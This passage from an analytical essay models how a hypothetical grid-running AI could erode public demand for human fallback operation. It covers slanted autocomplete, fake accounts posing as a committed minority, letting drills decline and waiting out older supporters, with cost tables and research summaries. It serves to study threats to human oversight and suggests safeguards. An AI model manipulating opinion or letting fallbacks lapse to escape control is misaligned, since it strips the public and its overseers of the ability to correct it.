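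In 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested whether biased autocomplete changes people's opinions on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions moved about half a point towards the AI's side on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions moved people more than pre-written arguments did, and warnings before or after the task didn't prevent the shift. This is worrying because a warning had halved the effect of persuasive chatbots. But the survey came after a single writing task, so the shift may fade, as the effects of conversations do.

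This may happen partly because people argue less with a sentence they are writing themselves. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A citizen writing to her member of parliament about the drills might get three suggestions about their cost and none about wartime, her main reason for wanting human operators. She could agree with every word she sent and still leave that reason out.

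The researchers in these experiments deliberately gave the assistants a slant. Without one, there may be nothing to pass on. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier German-language study in which neither an assistant's suggestions nor the students' writing showed significant gender bias. So the experiments show what a slanted assistant can do, but they don't establish that ordinary assistants are changing what people want.

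An assistant can also make people's demands look weaker than they are. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) asked people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on AI than among those who wrote without it. If officials judged support for human operators by letters that the public wrote with AI, they could mistake strong feelings for mild ones. The writers would still want the same things, but an AI under a demand-weighted measure might be required to do less.

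### Reach without advertising

Unlike a campaign chatbot, an assistant that people already use for their own purposes doesn't have to find people willing to talk. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft or refine text, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) notes that LinkedIn already offers a tool that improves users' posts, and argues that slants in such tools can shift the opinions of whole groups.

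Suppose half of a country's 50 million people use an assistant with a slight slant against the drills. If it changed the mind of one user in a hundred, it would win over 250,000 people, about six times as many as the text-message campaign in the earlier example. A shift of 5 percentage points, similar to some of those on X, would win over 1.25 million. Both figures are far below the 15 million people in the break-even example, but either could decide a close referendum. The grid AI would have this reach only if it was also the assistant or shared its slant.

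Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, looked for harmful influence in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest for three risks: that the user might come to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions that should reflect the user's own values.

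The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The rate of moderate or severe risk was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% in those about society and culture, and under 1% in those about software.

These figures measure the potential for harm. Signs that users had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Of the three kinds of harm, taking on a value judgement that is not one's own is the closest to a change in wants, and Sharma and colleagues detected no cases of it. But they could detect a case only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. People whose wants have changed rarely say so, so the study provides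 little evidence about how often that happens.

Users also rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk higher than other conversations. Many had asked for the AI's verdict, for example on whether they were in the wrong. In those cases, the AI would be replacing people's judgement at their own request, without having to overcome resistance.

### Losing influence without a plan

A country can lose control of its institutions even if no AI is trying to take control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Voters and customers can make demands, and governments also need workers to pay taxes and soldiers to fight. If AI replaces those workers and soldiers, governments and companies have less reason to look after people, and people have less leverage over them. Competition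 speeds this up, because organisations that keep humans in charge may lose to those that don't.

They also argue that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them, so if AI systems produce more of the news, stories and companionship that people grow up with, those systems will also influence what the next generation wants. A child who grows up with an AI-run grid may never develop her grandparents' wish for people to run it, so no one would need to persuade her to give that wish up.

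Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* about an AI that faithfully does what people intend. They argue that changing an intention can be an easy way to satisfy it, even for an AI that isn't seeking power. In their simulations, truthful AI systems that coerced no one still drastically changed simulated people's goals, even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulated people were simple learning programs, so this shows only that small, steady pressures can add up.

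Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which covers whole societies over decades, has not been tested in a comparable way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In the grid example, a long blackout or a war could interrupt the process by reminding people why they had wanted human operators.

### When a fallback falls out of use

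The break-even calculation treated upkeep and influence as separate expenses, but cutting upkeep may itself change what people want. Suppose the government halves the number of drills to save money. The operators get less practice, and the next drill goes badly. Engineering students see no future in the job and choose another. Kulveit and colleagues call this *anticipatory disinvestment*, where people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely. The union that defended the drills loses members. Voters then hear that a manual restart would probably fail and correctly conclude that human operation is no longer worth much. The fallback has lost operators and supporters without the AI arguing against it.

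Researchers have measured parts of this process in other settings, such as the fall in Polish doctors' unaided detection rates and the effect of X's algorithm on opinions. Nobody seems to have followed the same people as they stop using an alternative, lose the skill to use it, and then lose interest in it, so the connection between these steps is plausible but inferred.

Regular drills preserve the ability to return to human operation, and they may also preserve the demand for it. They keep people employed who have a reason to defend human operation, and they show everyone else that it still works, which makes people less likely to stop wanting it because it seems out of reach. If drills do preserve demand, a country that values them only as practice will spend too little on them. But drills might reduce demand if they caused blackouts or raised bills. A country could test the effect by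 holding drills monthly in randomly chosen regions and yearly in the others, and surveying residents over several years.

A mandate to test whether operators can restart the grid would expose neglect at the first failed test, when there might still be enough concerned voters to get it fixed.

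## Would enough people go on wanting the alternatives?

The number of concerned voters needed to keep an alternative available depends on who has the power to preserve it. Suppose 40% of the electorate wants human operators to remain available. If a simple majority can abolish the drills, the other 60% can do so without the grid AI changing anyone's mind. If any tenth of the electorate can preserve the drills, for example by signing for them each year, the AI has to reduce support from 40% to just under 10%. It would have to win over more than three quarters of the supporters, including many who have already heard its case and rejected it.

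### The price of the last supporters

The break-even formula charged the same $74 for each person. As a more realistic illustration, take a country of 50 million with 20 million supporters of human operation. Suppose they range evenly from people who would give it up at no cost to the AI to people who would take $148 each to persuade, so the average is still $74. The AI starts with the easiest. If it has to win over a share q of the supporters, the last one costs $148 × q, and the whole campaign costs:

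20 million × $148 × q² ÷ 2

| Share of the country that can preserve human operation | Supporters the AI must win over | Cost of the last supporter | Cost of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | None | None | None |
| One third | 17% | $25 | $41 million |
| One quarter | 38% | $56 | $208 million |
| One tenth | 75% | $111 | $833 million |
| One hundredth | 98% | $144 | $1.4 billion |

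Reducing the share of people who want the alternatives to a tenth costs about 20 times as much as reducing it to a third, although the AI has to win over only four and a half times as many people. The remaining tenth are probably the operators and people who refuse to discuss politics with a machine.

Even so, a rising price may not protect the drills. With yearly renewals over 20 years, as in the earlier example, the campaign in the last row would cost about $25 billion, still less than the $40 billion for upkeep. Supporters who could not be persuaded at any price would protect them better. If a quarter of supporters were this firm, they would make up a tenth of the country, and the 10% rule would hold however much the AI spent. Evidence that adults' values are fairly stable suggests that such people exist, but it doesn't show how many there are.

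The law that lets a tenth preserve the drills also needs protection. If a simple majority can repeal it, the first row of the table applies to the AI again.

### Does a quiet public agree?

Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, argues in *Power* (2005) that shaping wants is the most effective form of power. Earlier researchers had measured power by counting who got their way in open disputes. Their critics added the ability to keep an issue off the agenda, so that people's complaints never reach a vote. Lukes thinks both groups overlooked cases where no dispute arises because one party has got another to want what suits it. The grid AI could win a referendum on the drills, or draft budgets that never mention them. On his view, it would have the most power over a public that never thought of asking for them. He therefore rejects the assumption that people who don't complain must genuinely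 agree.

This claim is about how well the method works, and it gives little information about the resources the method takes. Lukes also quotes the sociologist Barrington Moore, who objected to the idea that values persist by inertia. Moore pointed out that every generation has to learn them again, and that societies have punched, jailed, bribed and flattered people to make sure they do. Past rulers therefore needed schools, newspapers and prisons to shape what people wanted, while an AI that already talked to everyone might need much less.

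The best-known reply comes from the political scientist James Scott, whose work Lukes discusses at length. Scott studied slaves, serfs and members of "untouchable" castes, who deferred to their masters in public. Among themselves they told jokes about the masters, sang songs and predicted a day when the roles would be reversed. Scott called this the *hidden transcript*. If he is right, an AI might have changed far fewer minds than a lack of petitions for human operators would suggest.

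Lukes answers that Scott took his evidence mostly from places with open coercion, where people had obvious reasons to resent their rulers and to hide it. Real consent, or real resignation, may be more common where the pressure is mild. He adds that consent and resignation can coexist, even in the same person. The grid seems closer to the mild case, since nobody punishes a citizen who asks for human operators and everyone gets reliable electricity. But Scott finds hidden transcripts in every situation, and in The Conversation's *When the revolution becomes the state it becomes my enemy again* he gives politeness as an example. A customer who tells the AI that the service is fine may only be being polite.

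Scott did allow that people might come to accept their position if they had no private place to speak freely, as in some prisons and thought-reform camps. This exception could matter more for AI than it did for serfs, because an assistant that people confide in and use to write to their friends takes part in conversations that used to be private. A union hall where engineers can complain about the AI without it taking part may therefore support the drills more than one would expect from the union's membership figures.

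### How hidden demand can return

The economist Timur Kuran modelled what happens when many people express preferences in public that differ from the ones they hold in private, which he calls *preference falsification*. In the model in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), each person weighs reputation against integrity. They gain more reputation by siding with a larger camp, and they lose more integrity the further their public view is from their private one. As the opposition seems to grow, people with milder private objections become willing to join it, which makes it larger still.

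A small example shows how sudden this can be. Suppose ten people on a town council privately want human operators back. One will say so whatever happens. Two will speak once two others have, and the remaining seven will speak once three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others have, respectively. At first only one person speaks, so the council looks almost unanimous in favour of the AI. Then a short blackout annoys one of the two people who needed two others, and she decides to speak after only one. The other then speaks too, and each new speaker prompts the next until all ten have spoken, even though only one person's willingness to speak has changed.

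Kuran used the theory to explain why revolutions surprise even people who have good reason to expect them. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it would succeed. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of communist rule misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

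For the grid AI, making supporters feel alone would probably take less effort than changing what they want. But the demand would still exist and could resurface suddenly. A country could also lose the drills while plenty of people still wanted them. If the 10% rule relied on public signatures, it might fail even though a fifth of the country would vote for human operation in private. A secret ballot would avoid this problem. Kuran defines a private preference as the position someone would take in such a ballot.

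However, there may not be much hidden demand. Iranians who opposed the Shah faced his secret police, whereas someone who defends human operators risks little more than looking old-fashioned. Any hidden demand may also fade. Kuran argues that preference falsification distorts public debate, which gradually changes what people want in private. If nobody argues publicly for human operation, younger people never hear the case for it.

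### How large does a committed group have to be?

Kuran's model also suggests that the last public supporters of human operation would be the most outspoken, because people with the strongest private views find it hardest to misrepresent them. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a committed group like this can win back a majority.

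The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round they paired the members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people named the face, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to keep using a different name.

In the five groups where these people made up less than 25%, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new one at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% of the others switched. In one pair of groups, one extra person made the difference between failure and success.

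This is encouraging for a committed minority, but it doesn't show that a quarter of an electorate would be enough. The players had no attachment to either name and lost money whenever they disagreed with a partner, while a voter loses nothing by disagreeing with her neighbour about the grid. The players also changed only their behaviour, not what they wanted. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure, although their model predicts that an only slightly larger group could move people who favoured the old convention.

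The AI could use the same mechanism. Centola and colleagues mention that the Chinese government has paid people to steer social media discussions anonymously. An AI running thousands of accounts could, for very little money, make it look as if a quarter of an online forum were committed to its view, and the real supporters of human operation would then seem eccentric.

### Open but unused

A country might keep an alternative fully available and still find that hardly anyone wants it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) offered some students at two Beijing universities 18 months of free access to a tool that bypasses China's internet censorship. Only 55% activated it, while 86% of the students given a free video streaming account activated that within a week. Of the students who actively used the bypass tool, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news.

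Another group received the same tool and four months of encouragement. Newsletters about foreign news sites had no visible effect. Then the researchers paid small sums for correct answers to quizzes about the news, and students who had activated the tool began spending an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. They kept reading after the payments stopped. By the end of the experiment, students in this group were willing to pay 34% more for uncensored access than before, and about 23% of them bought a subscription, though some probably wanted it for Google and social media as well as news. The group had also become more sceptical of the government.

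Chen and Yang conclude that demand was low because the students had underestimated what uncensored news was worth, not because of fear or a lack of interest in politics. The students learned its value by reading it. This suggests that preserving an option does not preserve the wish for it, but that the wish can be easy to revive. A country that wanted citizens to value human operators might do better to let each town spend an evening under human control than to post leaflets about the drills.

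The comparison is limited because a newspaper is useful on the day someone reads it, whereas human operation is useful mainly in a crisis. An ordinary evening of human operation might convince people that the AI does the job better. Demand also didn't spread far by itself. When a student actively read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that encouraging every student would be enough to inform the whole student population, but giving many more students access without encouragement would not. Somebody outside the system would have to organise and fund that encouragement, as the researchers did in Beijing.

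### What modern autocrats spend their money on

Rulers have faced a choice somewhat like the grid AI's, between restricting what people do and influencing what they think. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, show that many have moved towards influence. Their data cover leaders of non-democracies who came to power after 1945 and lasted at least five years. Of those who took office in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% for leaders who took office in the 1970s to 16% for those who took office in the 2000s.

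The newer rulers rely on controlling information, but they rarely try to give people new values. Hitler and Stalin promoted whole ideologies, while leaders such as Alberto Fujimori in Peru mostly tried to convince the public that they were competent. If autocrats tend to choose what works for the least money, changing beliefs about who governs well seems cheaper than changing what people want from a government. But Guriev and Treisman give other reasons for the shift, including better education, pressure from human rights groups and the decline of ideologies after the Cold War, so we can't infer the costs directly from the trend.

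Controlling information also costs money. In *A theory of informational autocracy* (2020), Guriev and Treisman describe citizens who judge a ruler by their living standards, by state propaganda and by what a well-informed elite tells them through independent media. The ruler can spend money on propaganda, censorship, police or buying off the elite. Fujimori's intelligence chief paid television stations million-dollar bribes for favourable coverage. For the grid, the informed elite are the engineers who can read the operating records. An AI that ran the grid badly would have to silence them or win them over, and everyone else would still find out if there were a long blackout.

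An AI that ran the grid well would have no such problem, because the public's good opinion of it would be correct.

### One adviser for everyone

All of these sources of resistance assume that people form their views at least partly independently. That may change if everyone consults the same AI. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group in which one AI learns from its users' beliefs and then advises them. Each user treats the advice as independent evidence, although it already includes her own opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. The AI then learns from her strengthened belief. The group ends up confident in a false belief whenever:

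(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N is the number of members including the AI, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's belief. With 100 users, the condition holds if both weights are above 0.1. Below the threshold, the group converges on the truth.

The outcome isn't certain for a country, even though it has far more than 100 people, because the weight given to any one person usually shrinks as a group grows. The users in the model also never talk to each other. Qiu and colleagues ran a second simulation with 100 agents run on a small language model. On one topic the agents started in two opposing camps, and after 200 rounds of consulting a shared authority, nearly all held the same view.

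The evidence from real users is less clear. In records of conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models, Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of ideas in people's messages fell suddenly after new versions came out, and stayed lower. They also found that variety rose in some cases, perhaps because people had learned to use the models for more things. People's messages to a chatbot are also a poor guide to what they want from their country.

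A large experiment found no sign of convergence after one conversation. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, mostly about policies. They compared the results with earlier *deliberative polls*, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. On average, the models moved opinions in similar directions to the polls. But the polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on a ten-point scale, and the models did not. The overall spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 points after people talked to a model about policies, though this was not clearly different from the change among people who had only talked about travel.

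The same experiment suggests that competition between AI companies may not keep opinions varied. The six models came from six developers, and Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how they affected people's views. However, nobody had told these models to take a side. An assistant that worked for the engineers' union and argued for the drills would presumably have a different effect from the grid AI.

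Two studies suggest that such disagreement can be useful. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot that opposed its users' views shifted their opinions more than two other types of chatbot. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans became less hostile to the other party after talking to a chatbot that defied expectations, either by sharing their party but disagreeing with them or by belonging to the other party but agreeing with them. People can become less hostile and still want different things, and less hostility might help supporters of human operation from opposing parties work together.

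Separate institutions make the AI's task harder because it has to succeed with all of them. Suppose each of five groups, such as the union, the army and three political parties, could sustain enough demand on its own, and the AI has an 80% chance of winning over any one of them. If their decisions are independent, its chance of winning over all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If all five take advice from the same assistant and tend to change their minds together, the chance could be close to 80%.

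### Voters who never knew the alternative

An AI might not have to win over the people who support the alternatives today if it could outlast them. David Yang, who grew up in China and is one of the economists behind the Beijing experiment, suggests in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) that a generation raised with a blocked internet may want little from outside it. People who grow up with an AI-run grid could likewise have little desire for alternatives to it.

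Suppose 40% of voters of every age want human operators, but only 5% of new voters do. If people vote for 60 years, a sixtieth of the electorate is replaced each year, and support after t years is:

40% − 35% × t ÷ 60

Even if nobody changes their mind, generational change brings support below a third after about 11 years and below a tenth after about 51. But the AI has to maintain the control rooms while it waits, which at $2 billion a year costs about $103 billion over 51 years. The campaign to win over three quarters of the supporters, with yearly renewals, would cost about $37 billion over the same period. Generational change therefore makes persuasion easier, but waiting is still expensive unless the AI can let the drills decline in the meantime.

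The outcome depends mostly on the share of new voters who want human operators. If 15% of them did, support would level off at 15% and never fall below 10%. A country with the 10% rule would have to interest only slightly more than 10% of young people, perhaps through engineering courses, military service or a school visit to a control room on a drill night.
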